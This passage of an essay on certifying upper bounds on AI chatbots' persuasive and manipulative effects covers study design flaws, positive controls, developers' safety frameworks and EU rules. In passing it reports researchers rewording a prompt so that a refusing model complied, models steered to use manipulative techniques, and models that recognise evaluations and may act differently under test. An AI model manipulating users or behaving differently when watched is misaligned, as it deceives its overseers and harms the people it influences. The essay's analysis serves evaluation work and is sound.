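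The model's most quoted figure, a factor of 1.42 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, is a prediction for a hypothetical "typical" task of the same kind, not an estimate for the core sequence. Its upper limit matches that of the primary result only by coincidence. The prediction assumes that the five tasks are representative of others, and five tasks provide little information about how much the effect varies.

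Hong and colleagues conclude that uplift is probably modest and that the data exclude effects above 2.6. Nobody had set a margin, so whether this is reassuring depends on how large an effect would worry the reader. A reader who would worry about a doubling can estimate its probability from the posterior. If the posterior is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies a probability of about 13% that AI at least doubles the success rate on a typical task.

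## Showing that the experiment could have detected manipulation

Confidence bounds and credible bounds allow for chance, but not for flaws that make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Suppose a chatbot moves opinion by 5 points among people who talk to it, but 20% of its group type a word or two and ignore the replies. If their opinions stay the same, the measured effect is

0.8 × 5 = 4 points.

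This error makes it harder to show that chatbots persuade people, so researchers trying to show that can tolerate it. But it makes it easier for a developer to show that the effect is below 5 points.

When some of the chatbot group never engages, recruiting more people makes the test more likely to pass wrongly. With a margin of 5 points and a true effect of 5 points, a one-sided test should pass only 5% of the time. If a fifth of the group never engages, and ratings vary as much as in the label experiment, the test passes 20% of the time with 500 people per group, 31% with 1,000 and 98% with 10,000. This happens because the people who don't engage lower the average effect to 4 points, and a larger study estimates that lower average more precisely.

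A developer trying to rule out an effect has a reason to avoid errors that only add noise, because they widen the confidence interval and make the effect harder to rule out. It has no such reason to avoid errors that reduce the difference between groups, since these make the effect easier to rule out. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) draws this distinction for drug trials, where patients not taking their pills can reduce the difference between groups.

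### How a 5-point effect shrinks

The next table shows what several flaws would do to a true effect of 5 points. The percentages are made up.

| Flaw | Measured effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 20% of the chatbot group never engage | 4.0 |
| 10% of all participants answer the final questions at random | 4.5 |
| 30% of all participants start at the top of the scale and can't move up | 3.5 |
| The comparison group reads material that moves it by 2 points | 3.0 |
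| All four, if they are unrelated | 1.3 |

The third flaw depends on the choice of topics and questions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr left enough room for opinions to move in either direction. When they selected their 60 issues, they penalised those on which nearly everyone already agreed or disagreed, and first ratings averaged about 50 out of 100. Their anger scale, which ran from 1 to 7, left much less room for a decrease. Group averages were between 1.7 and 1.9, so no notice could have lowered average anger by a full point.

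Yes-or-no outcomes can have the same problem. In their first study, Chen and colleagues counted anyone who expressed any support for a policy as a supporter, so a chatbot could not add to the count by talking to people who already supported it. In a second study, with 6,157 people in November 2025, they had the chatbot argue against each participant's existing view, so everyone had room to change sides.

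A chatbot's refusals also reduce its measured effect. Before the label experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that GPT-5.6-terra refused to argue for one flat-tax policy in 5 of 10 test runs. They reworded the policy slightly, and the model then argued for it in all 10. Without the change, the measured effect on that issue might have been about half as large. Refusals should count if the claim is about the chatbot as the public will meet it, since they are part of its behaviour, but not if the claim is about what the model could do for someone who finds a wording that works.

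### Everyone assigned, or only those who complied?

Drug trials usually compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the alternative, including people who never took their pills. This *intention-to-treat* analysis keeps the groups comparable by leaving them as random assignment made them. It is cautious when the aim is to show that a drug works. But the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) warns that it is not necessarily cautious when the aim is to show that a difference is small, and that a trial can wrongly pass as a result.

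Researchers therefore often add a *per-protocol* analysis, which includes only people who followed the study's instructions. This removes the dilution but may introduce a different bias, because people who engage with a chatbot differ from people who don't.

Suppose the 80% who are inclined to engage would rate a policy at 50 on average without persuasion, and the other 20% would rate it at 60. The comparison group contains both groups and averages 52. If the chatbot raises the engaged people's average rating from 50 to 55, comparing them with the whole comparison group gives an effect of 3 points instead of 5. If the engaged people would have started at 55 and the others at 45, the same 5-point increase would be measured as 7 points. Adjusting for first ratings helps, but the two groups may also differ in unmeasured ways.

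A better correction uses the full groups and divides the difference between them by the share who engaged:

4 / 0.8 = 5 points.

Statisticians call the result the *complier average causal effect*. It is valid if the chatbot had no effect on the people who ignored it and nobody in the comparison group used it. The upper bound needs the same correction, which raises a bound of 4.4 points to 5.5, so a chatbot that seemed to pass with an equivalence margin of 5 points no longer does.

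The hard part is deciding who engaged. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, the median conversation had seven turns, with 68 words from the participant and 614 from the chatbot. A participant who typed about ten words per turn could have been bored, or could have been reading attentively with little to add. Researchers who want a safe upper bound should use a strict definition of engagement. If they count only half of the group as engaged, they divide the bound by 0.5 and get 8 points. That is too high if some of the others also engaged, but overestimating the bound won't produce a false pass.

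Removing careless participants before random assignment is better still, since this can't make the groups differ. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr excluded 56 people who failed to write a coherent answer to an open question and 53 who failed two attention checks. Afterwards, 97.8% of the label group correctly recalled the label, so inattention is a poor explanation for the label's tiny effect.

### Assay sensitivity

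A study with no visible flaws may still be unable to detect the effect it tests for. Drug regulators call this ability *assay sensitivity*, which the FDA document defines as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference between treatments demonstrates assay sensitivity, but finding them similar does not, because they would also look similar in a trial that could not tell any treatments apart.

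One substitute for direct evidence is a record of earlier trials with the same design regularly finding the effect, provided the new trial was run as carefully as they were. Even drugs that work often lack such a record. The FDA notes that well-run trials of treatments for depression, anxiety and pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. Of more than 30 trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack, only a few showed a significant improvement in survival or another cardiovascular benefit.

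Experiments on AI persuasion have detected effects more consistently, but not always. Argyle and colleagues found no significant effect of their motivational interview on views about immigration, although their other treatments worked. Past success in detecting effects on one type of outcome is also weak evidence that an experiment can detect effects on another. Many studies have found changes in people's ratings of policies, but far fewer have measured whether people spend money.

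The stronger remedy is a *positive control*, a group that receives an influence known to work. If this group changes and the tested group does not, researchers know that the experiment could have detected a change. For trials meant to show that a drug does not have a particular side effect, the FDA document says researchers should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it.

### The heart-rhythm model

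The test that most new drugs undergo for effects on heart rhythm is a closer model for persuasion than the FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority, which does not cover safety claims. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, and a long QT interval can lead to dangerous rhythms. *The thorough QT/QTc study* (Darpo, 2010) describes how companies normally compare the drug with a placebo and a positive control in healthy volunteers, and make the study large enough to rule out a lengthening of more than 10 milliseconds.

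Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agree on common rules for drug trials through the International Conference on Harmonisation. These rules require the positive control's effect to be significantly above zero. The study must also be able to detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds, the size at which regulators start to worry. A company can show this with a control whose effect is clearly above 5 milliseconds, or with one whose effect is close to 5 milliseconds and significantly above zero. In either case, the measured effect should be similar to the control's usual effect. A control with a very large effect is less convincing, because a study could detect it and still miss an effect of 5 milliseconds.

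The same conditions make sense for persuasion. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the positive control is a chatbot that normally moves opinion by 12 points, but careless participants halve every effect in the study. With about 500 people per group, the control's 6-point effect is still five standard errors above zero, so the study seems sensitive. Yet a tested chatbot with a true effect of 5 points would appear to have an effect of 2.5 points, below the margin. Researchers could notice the problem because the control had only half its usual effect.

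If the flaws shrink both effects in the same proportion, researchers can roughly correct for them. The control kept half of its usual effect, so they would double the tested chatbot's upper bound. An apparently safe bound of 2.2 points would become 4.4. The correction is rough because the control's usual effect is an estimate and some flaws, such as too little room on the scale, do not shrink all effects equally.

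A weaker control, with a usual effect of about 3 points, tests the study's sensitivity more directly. With the label experiment's spread of ratings, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect requires about 520 people per group. An 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point effect when the true effect is zero requires the same number, so adding a positive control increases the total sample by half.

Suitable positive controls exist for opinions about policy. In the UK studies, a static message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and researchers could reuse such messages on the same issues. Positive controls for manipulation are harder to justify, because researchers would have to manipulate people deliberately. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, so they kept the stakes low. A low-stakes positive control can't prove that the experiment would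 have detected manipulation of someone in a crisis.

### Do the published experiments have a positive control?

In the label experiment, the third group saw the same label plus a disclosure of the chatbot's intent. This group works as a positive control for all three outcomes on which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr claimed equivalence, although it was not meant as one. The table compares its effects, relative to the label alone, with the registered margins.

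| Outcome | Margin | Effect of disclosing intent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (0–100) | ±3.7 | −6.83 | −9.26 to −4.40 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | ±5.2 | −5.02 | −7.78 to −2.26 |
| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | ±0.4 | +0.62 | 0.41 to 0.83 |

For persuasion and perceived manipulation, the whole interval lies beyond the margin. For warmth, the effect is close to the margin and clearly different from zero. All three effects meet the ICH's conditions on size. The experiment could therefore detect meaningful effects of a notice, which makes its null results for the label much more convincing.

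Whether the control had its usual effect is harder to check, because the experiment was partly meant to measure this disclosure's effect. The disclosure also only reduced persuasion, so it is weaker evidence that the experiment would have detected a label that made the chatbot more credible. Some participants may have reported less change because the card told them that the chatbot wanted to change their opinion, not because they were less convinced. In that case, the control shows that notices affect the ratings, but not that the ratings track beliefs.

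It is also a control for the label, not the chatbot. To support a claim that a chatbot has little influence, researchers would need a positive control for persuasion, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

Google DeepMind's experiments included an explicit-steering group, in which Gemini 3 Pro was instructed to use manipulative techniques. For some outcomes, this group shows that the experiments could have detected manipulation. In the health studies, the model flipped fewer people than the cards did without explicit steering, but significantly more than the cards with it. The result with explicit steering makes it much less likely that the model flipped fewer people without it because participants were too bored to be moved by any chatbot.

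The explicit-steering group can't serve as a positive control for the five outcomes on which it did not differ significantly from the cards. In the health studies, between 10% and 11% of people in every group gave up bonus money for a supplement. The model may have had no influence on spending, or hardly anyone may have been willing to pay for an invented supplement after any conversation. No group's results show that the outcome could change, so the upper bound of 3.5 percentage points calculated earlier is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding a group that saw no information would have helped, because the one-sided cards could then have served as a positive control.

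Chen and colleagues had a real positive control on immigration, where a video by a human advocate clearly raised support compared with an unrelated video. They lost the control on the minimum wage because of the technical fault that turned the human advertisement into a blank page. If the chatbot had failed to load instead, the experiment would have seemed sensitive and the chatbot harmless, so researchers also have to check the transcripts. Chen and colleagues did so and found that the chatbots had agreed to argue for the assigned position in every conversation.

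### Which version of the system?

A sensitive experiment can still test too weak a version of the system. A chatbot with its default instructions may rarely try to persuade anyone, so a bound on its effect does not apply to the same model used by a political campaign.

Developers can't assume that instructions which worked well for one model will make another as persuasive as it can be. In their first study, Chen and colleagues gave half of the chatbots a plain instruction to persuade, and gave the other half the instructions to use facts and evidence that had worked best in the UK studies. The table shows the effects on support in percentage points, pooled over both issues.

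| Model | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

Each figure has a standard error of 1.1 or 1.2 points, so chance could easily explain the differences for the first three models. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the 4.4-point drop for GPT-4.1. A developer who tested GPT-4.1 only with the instructions that had the best published record would have underestimated its effect by about a quarter. It is safer to test several sets of instructions and require the upper bound to be below the margin for each.

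Drug companies test more than the normal dose. The ICH allows a company to omit the positive control from a heart-rhythm study if the company has data on exposures well above the highest that patients are likely to experience, commonly about twice as high. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a version instructed and fine-tuned to be as persuasive as possible. If this version passes, the ordinary one probably would too. If it fails, the ordinary version may still be acceptable, but the developer would have to test it separately.

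Fine-tuning matters most when a developer publishes the model itself, since anyone can then train it further. In the UK studies, additional training made models considerably more persuasive. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of measuring the extra harm people can do with an AI model's help. It recommends varying the conditions most likely to increase that harm, including fine-tuning, access to tools, computing power per answer, and users' experience with the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in an experiment does not guarantee it in ordinary use.

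Experiments and products also differ in the personal data they use. In the UK studies, using personal data added less than half a point, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that other researchers found messages tailored to psychological profiles significantly more persuasive, perhaps because the tailoring was done differently. An assistant with a year of someone's conversations stored also has far more information about that person than a survey can collect. Voice may matter too. The chatbots in the persuasion experiments discussed here communicated in writing, so the resulting bounds do not extend to a system that speaks.

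### Weeks of contact

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions before and after a single session, so there is little direct evidence about how a chatbot's influence builds up over weeks. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, criticise single-session measurement as too narrow because persuasion also includes slower changes, such as shifts in where people look for information.

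A chatbot that moves users by 2 points per conversation could pass a single-session test with a margin of 3 and still have a much larger effect on regular users. Suppose 40% of any shift remains after a month, as in the UK studies, and the shift keeps fading at that rate. If every conversation has the same effect as the first, a user who talks to the chatbot once a month will eventually be about 3.3 points from where she would have been without it. With weekly conversations, the figure is about 10 points.

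The model overestimates the effect beyond some number of conversations, since it predicts an implausible 66 points for daily use. A chatbot runs out of new arguments, and users get used to its methods or lose interest. But it might also gain their trust. Neither a single session nor a follow-up survey a month later can show which of these matters more, because neither measures how the effects of repeated conversations add up. The survey only measures how the effect of one conversation fades.

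A direct test would randomly assign people to use a persuasive or a neutral version of a chatbot for several weeks. Long studies are especially prone to bias towards zero because participants drop out and members of the comparison group may use similar chatbots at home. If 30% of the comparison group do so and are influenced as much as the treatment group, a 5-point effect appears as 3.5 points.

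Drug researchers sometimes use a *randomised withdrawal* design instead. They take patients who have been on a drug for a long time and randomly assign some of them to stop. Researchers could do the same with people who have used an assistant for months, by switching some of them to a neutral version. Participants would then already have months of use when the study starts. However, this design detects only influence that fades after people stop. If the assistant has changed their minds permanently, both groups will keep the same opinions and the study will find no effect. According to the FDA document, such trials also tend to find larger effects than would occur in the general population, since people who could not tolerate the drug have already stopped taking it. Similarly, people who disliked the assistant would have stopped using it before the study began.

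### People who choose to talk to a chatbot

Experiments can also overstate real-world effects. Researchers pay participants to have a conversation that most people would never start. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete two rounds, and they point out that people could ignore a real campaign or leave sooner. People who had read about the chatbot's intent stayed in the conversation and wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 compared with 3.0), but the experiment can't show how many would have declined to start it.

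The people who leave a conversation with a chatbot may be the ones a campaign most wants to reach. Wardle and colleagues analysed transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and found that resistance was central among the participants most invested in a theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible, and outside a study they could have ended the conversation.

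Researchers can study voluntary engagement by randomising the invitation. Suppose a campaign invites 50,000 people to talk to its chatbot and leaves another 50,000 alone. If 5% of those invited accept and the chatbot moves their ratings by 10 points, the average difference between the groups is 0.5 points. With the label experiment's spread of ratings, the 95% upper bound is 0.7 points per person invited. Dividing by the 5% who accepted gives an upper bound of 14 points per person who talked to the chatbot.

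Both bounds are correct. The first matters for an election, where the outcome depends on the whole electorate. The second matters for protecting users, and quoting the first instead would hide a strong effect if few people responded. Low take-up also makes the second bound so imprecise that the researchers would need 400 times as many people to match the precision they would get if everyone had accepted. They can avoid this by randomly assigning people to a persuasive or a neutral version only after they have started a conversation on their own.

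The persuasion effect can be larger or smaller when people choose what to ask a chatbot. People who ask about their pension have a real decision to make, pay attention to the answer and may already trust the system. A paid participant assigned a question about farm subsidies has no such reason to listen. But people with more at stake may check the advice elsewhere.

A developer may argue that paid, attentive participants are easier to influence than the public, so a laboratory bound is cautious. This argument is fairly strong for a campaign's chatbot that strangers can ignore, but much weaker for an assistant that people already consult every day, because its users have chosen to listen to it and may have been talking with it for months.

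## What developers and regulators require, and what a certificate should state

Google DeepMind tests models for manipulation in experiments with people, but neither its safety framework nor its published results for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro give a number for the effect those tests should rule out. xAI relies on a word game between two AI models. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's main safety policies set no threshold for persuasion, and EU law prohibits manipulation that causes "significant harm" without defining how much harm is significant. So anyone who wants to claim that "the effect is below Δ" has to decide what that claim should contain.

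### Google's harmful manipulation level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company handles severe risks from its most advanced models. Version 3.1, published in April, defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory and expects to revise it.

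A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI, so the framework at least specifies a comparison group. It doesn't quantify "substantially" or "severe", and it doesn't list the high-stakes contexts.

Google also sets an *alert threshold* slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. This resembles a cautious margin, but the threshold can draw on expert opinion as well as test results. Google may also update the threshold after a model crosses it, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. That may be reasonable for a new kind of test, where the first threshold is partly a guess. But outsiders can't check whether Google had a good reason to move a threshold if they never knew its value.

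A model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk. Google requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is under control, only for models that reach a critical level. So a finding that a model has not reached a critical level means that Google does not have to write a safety case, even to support the finding itself.

### How Google cleared Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK, a smaller forerunner of the studies by Akbulut and colleagues. The analysis included 421 people who talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, and 189 who read flashcards. The outcomes were changes of opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition.

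If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, its stated rule is to say so and apply safeguards as if the model had. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model hasn't reached that level. Google initially took this approach to biological and chemical weapons risks with an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

For manipulation, Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level and gave two reasons. One was that the model's efficacy did not differ significantly from that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. As Kowal and colleagues pointed out, the odds of a belief change were on average about twice as high with the newer model. We can calculate how little such a null result excludes. If an odds ratio of 2 is not significant at the usual 5% level, its standard error on the logarithmic scale is at least

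ln(2) / 1.96 = 0.35,

and the 95% upper bound on the odds ratio is at least

exp(0.69 + 1.645 × 0.35) ≈ 3.5.

If 30% of people changed their minds with the old model, an odds ratio of 3.5 would mean that 60% did with the new one. The calculation treats the average as a single outcome and assumes that Google didn't correct for multiple tests. The difference was not significant, but the same data are consistent with the odds having more than tripled.

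The other reason was that the results "did not near alert thresholds". This is a better kind of argument, because it compares the effect with a limit instead of with zero. But the report's discussion of manipulation doesn't give the threshold or say whether Google compared it with the estimate or with an upper bound. The choice matters because if a model's true effect is exactly at the threshold, its estimate will be below the threshold about half the time, but its 95% upper bound will be below it only 5% of the time.

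Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and harm to democracy. Google reports that the rate of overtly harmful replies was low. A test that large could have supported a precise bound on propensity. If the testers had found no harmful replies and the prompts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1 in 25,000.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives one number for belief change, a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a baseline without AI. This was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and did not reach the alert threshold. The model card gives neither a confidence interval nor the threshold, so we can infer only that the threshold is above 3.6, if it is an odds ratio at all. In later experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 17% of people strengthened their view on an investment after reading cards and 49%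 did after talking to a manipulative Gemini 3 Pro, an odds ratio of about 4.7. That study covered another subject and three countries, so it doesn't contradict the model card, but readers can't tell whether 4.7 would have triggered an alert.

Google repeats the full assessment for a new version only if its size, origin and scores on general benchmarks suggest that its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. For instance, the safety assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* model card refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This saves work, and a smaller model will often be less persuasive. But post-training alone can make a model more persuasive, as the two versions of GPT-4o in the UK studies showed, and general benchmarks may not detect such a change.

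A longer report doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has 217 pages. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi praised its length but complained that it often gave no way to tell what a score meant.

### A word game and three other policies

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) tests manipulation with MakeMeSay, a game devised by OpenAI and played between two models, with no human participants. One model tries to get the other to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without saying it first, and loses if the other guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, and the older Grok 4 won 13%. xAI argues that because the game is particularly simple and Grok 4.20 plays it badly, the model doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

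The argument works only if a model that is bad at the game is also bad at persuading people, and there is evidence against this. Chen and colleagues found that Grok 4, which won only 13% of its word games, was highly persuasive in conversation with human participants, raising support for a policy by about 15 percentage points. Getting a chatbot to say a particular word by accident is a different skill from changing a person's mind about a policy.

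OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. In version 2, from April 2025, it dropped the category and said it would address persuasion in other ways, including by restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, had thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers both companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its overview of twelve companies' policies.

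Finding and banning propaganda campaigners, as OpenAI does, may prevent more harm than measuring attitude shifts, because a campaign needs an audience as well as a persuasive model. But usage rules don't measure how persuasive a model is, so neither company could use them to support a certificate.

### European rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The prohibition has several parts, all of which must apply:

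- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People consequently make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

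The first part concerns propensity and the third concerns efficacy, so an upper bound on efficacy covers only some of the prohibition. Even for efficacy, the bound is not enough, because Article 5 protects "a person or a group of persons", while an experiment bounds an average. A chatbot with an average effect near zero could still seriously harm a few people. Conversely, a chatbot that exceeds a margin may be persuading people honestly, which Article 5 allows. A certificate could be useful evidence that significant harm is unlikely, but it can't replace a legal judgement.

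The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a measurable limit. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. It defines harmful manipulation as a "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, aimed at the public on a large scale or at people who make important decisions. The definition mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Signatories must always assess this risk, along with the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also define their own *risk tiers*, based on capabilities.

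METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers who want to follow the code. Its August 2025 version proposes a concrete tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The tier for chemical and biological weapons refers to more than 100 deaths. METR left the tier for manipulation blank and wrote that developers should define a measurable one.

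The following table summarises these documents.

| Document | Human experiment | Numerical margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro report | Yes, 610 people | Not stated | Error bars in a chart only |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Size not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 card | No | None | None |
| OpenAI and Anthropic policies (2025) | None required for persuasion | None | None |
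| AI Act, Article 5 | None required | "Significant harm" | None required |
| METR's template for the EU code (August 2025) | Not specified for manipulation | Left blank | Not specified for manipulation |

### The case for measuring uplift in people

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should measure *harmful capability uplift*, meaning how much more harm a person can do with an AI model than with existing tools. Tests of the model alone miss this because they don't show what people would do with its answers. A model may produce dangerous text that nobody could use, or harmless-looking text that helps a determined person a lot.

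They list nine published studies of uplift, including several by Anthropic and others by OpenAI and Meta. All nine concern weapons or hacking, not persuasion. Four report a non-significant result without any estimate of the effect, and one of those four had eight people per condition. In another study, people did 1.7 times as well on a bioweapons-planning task with Claude Sonnet 4 as without it. This too was "not significant", but that is little reassurance because the study was too small to confirm an improvement of that size.

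Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend following non-significant results with equivalence tests, using policy-relevant bounds that researchers set in advance. They also want studies to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

In an ordinary significance test, higher power protects the public by making the test less likely to miss a dangerous effect. In a test against a margin, the 5% error rate limits the chance of clearing a dangerous system, and higher power mostly protects the developer of a harmless system from an inconclusive result. A regulator that wants more protection for the public should therefore lower the error rate. Lowering it from 5% to 1% while keeping 80% power requires a sample about 60% larger.

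They propose measuring uplift as the ratio of people's performance with the AI to their performance without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of a concerning effect. Ratios are easy to understand and allow comparisons between tasks, but they work less well for persuasion. In a control group that hears no arguments, opinions barely move on average, so the ratio divides by a number close to zero and can be very large even if the chatbot has little influence. The framework also measures how much a model helps someone who wants to do harm. For persuasion, that would mean comparing a propagandist who has the model with one who has only ordinary tools, which is a different experiment from measuring how a company's chatbot affects its users.

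Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a secure registry for confidential studies, with independent reviewers who check the methods before data collection. This would also help with persuasion studies, because a company could register its private tests without publishing its most effective manipulative instructions.

### A specimen certificate

Suppose a bank wants to claim that its savings assistant, Penny, does not steer customers into an expensive fund. Everything in this certificate is invented.

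| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Penny raises the share of people who choose the high-fee fund by less than 2 percentage points |
| System | Penny 2.1 with the bank's standard instructions, attached in full; text only; no memory of earlier conversations |
| Outcome (efficacy) | Choosing the fund for a real £20 deposit within a day of one conversation |
| Manipulative techniques (propensity) | None of the eight cues used by Akbulut and colleagues in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations; 95% upper bound 0.1% |
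| Comparison group | People who read a neutral page listing the same funds and fees |
| Population | UK adults with savings, recruited online, 4,000 per group; no separate claim for any subgroup |
| Topics | 100 savings decisions drawn at random from a fixed list of 900 |
| Margin and reason | 2 percentage points; Penny saves the average user £3 a year, and the fund costs each buyer £150 a year more than the alternatives |
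| Result | 424 of 4,000 chose the fund with Penny (10.6%) and 400 of 4,000 without (10.0%) |
| Upper bound and error rate | 1.8 percentage points; 5%, one-sided |
| Positive control | A third group read a leaflet praising the fund; usual effect 3 points, effect here 2.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3) |
| Preregistration | Full plan registered before recruitment; two earlier pilot studies disclosed |
| Who ran it | A university team paid by the bank; the regulator set the margin and approved the list of topics |
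| Void if | The model, instructions, tools or memory change; Penny is used in another language; six months pass |

Anyone can check the main result. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, and chance variation among participants gives a standard error of 0.68. The effect also varies from one savings decision to another, with an estimated standard deviation of 2 points, which adds 2/√100 = 0.2. The total standard error is

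√(0.68² + 0.2²) = 0.71,

so the upper bound is 0.6 + 1.645 × 0.71 = 1.77. Two per cent of Penny's group never had the conversation, and dividing by the 98% who did gives 1.8. This is below 2, so Penny passes.

Changing one field of the certificate is enough to invalidate its claim, so the summary "independent study finds Penny doesn't steer customers" leaves out too much. Each row of the next table changes one field and keeps the others fixed.

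| Changed field | New upper bound (points) | Does Penny pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of 1% instead of 5% | 2.3 | No |
| Margin of 1 point instead of 2 | 1.8 | No |
| Only people under 25 (500 per group, same percentages) | 3.9 | No |
| Comparison group that sees no information (9% choose the fund) | 2.8 | No |

With these changes, the bank is making a new claim that the data are not strong enough to support, but none of the changes makes Penny more dangerous.

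Changing the system is worse, because the old data may no longer apply to it. Suppose the bank adds one sentence to Penny's instructions, asking it to mention the bank's own funds first. The certificate is void, even though the model and its benchmark scores are unchanged. If the university team repeated the study with the new instructions and 492 of 4,000 people chose the fund, the difference would be 2.3 points, with a lower bound of 1.1 and an upper bound of 3.6. The new version would be neither cleared nor shown to be too persuasive, so the bank would need to have a larger study done or delete the added sentence.

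The entry on who ran the study matters because a bank that hires the researchers, writes the list of topics and owns the data can influence the result without breaking any statistical rule. Paying for an independent study is less of a problem if the researchers can publish whatever they find and someone else sets the margin.

A six-month expiry date is arbitrary but has a precedent. In a November 2025 revision of its template, METR has developers repeat the full risk assessment of their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed. Evidence about a chatbot can become outdated even if the chatbot doesn't change, because users may learn how to handle it or start to trust it more.

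The certificate should also be void if the system behaves differently outside the test. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier models, with mixed evidence on how much this affects results. A chatbot that detects signs of an experiment might avoid the pressure it would put on a real customer. The bank can check for this by comparing the rate of manipulative cues in the study with the rate in a random sample of ordinary conversations.

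Some developers may want to avoid repeating a study of 12,000 people for every small update. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new version's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier human studies. They would run new human trials as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a threshold. This could eventually work for persuasion, but it requires many comparable human studies, as well as benchmarks that track the effect. Grok 4's record in the word game suggests finding such a benchmark will be difficult.

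### How a certificate differs from a proof

A mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. For example, a programmer can prove that a filter will block every message containing a particular web address, whatever the chatbot writes. The proof requires no sampling of messages and has no error rate.

Nobody can prove in this way that a chatbot doesn't manipulate people, because the proof would need a formal definition of manipulation and a complete description of how people respond to arguments, and we have neither. A certificate is based on a sample instead. Penny's certificate covers a single conversation about a savings decision from one list, held with an adult from an online panel. It doesn't establish how Penny would affect a recently widowed customer who asks about an inheritance.

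Statisticians can prove that the method behind the certificate gives an upper bound below the true effect in at most 5% of studies, provided that assignment was random, outcomes were recorded correctly, and the method's other assumptions held. Whether a particular study met those conditions is an empirical question that no proof can settle.

The 5% is the chance that a system exactly at the margin will pass by mistake, not the share of certificates that are wrong. That share depends on which systems apply. Suppose 900 systems with no effect and 100 with an effect exactly at the margin apply. With 80% power, 720 of the systems with no effect pass and so do 5 of the others, so fewer than 1% of the certificates are wrong. If 900 systems are at the margin and 100 have no effect, 45 of the 125 certificates are wrong, or 36%. A regulator who expects mostly risky applicants therefore needs an error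 rate well below 5%.

### Would certificates give false comfort?

The main argument against certificates is that people will forget the conditions. A bank would advertise the headline result and leave the table in an appendix. Journalists and customers would think Penny is safe even for frightened or confused people who were never in the sample. Developers could also optimise for the test. If certificates cover only single conversations, a company has little reason to study what happens after a year of daily use. A company could also cite a regulator-approved certificate in court after a customer loses her savings.

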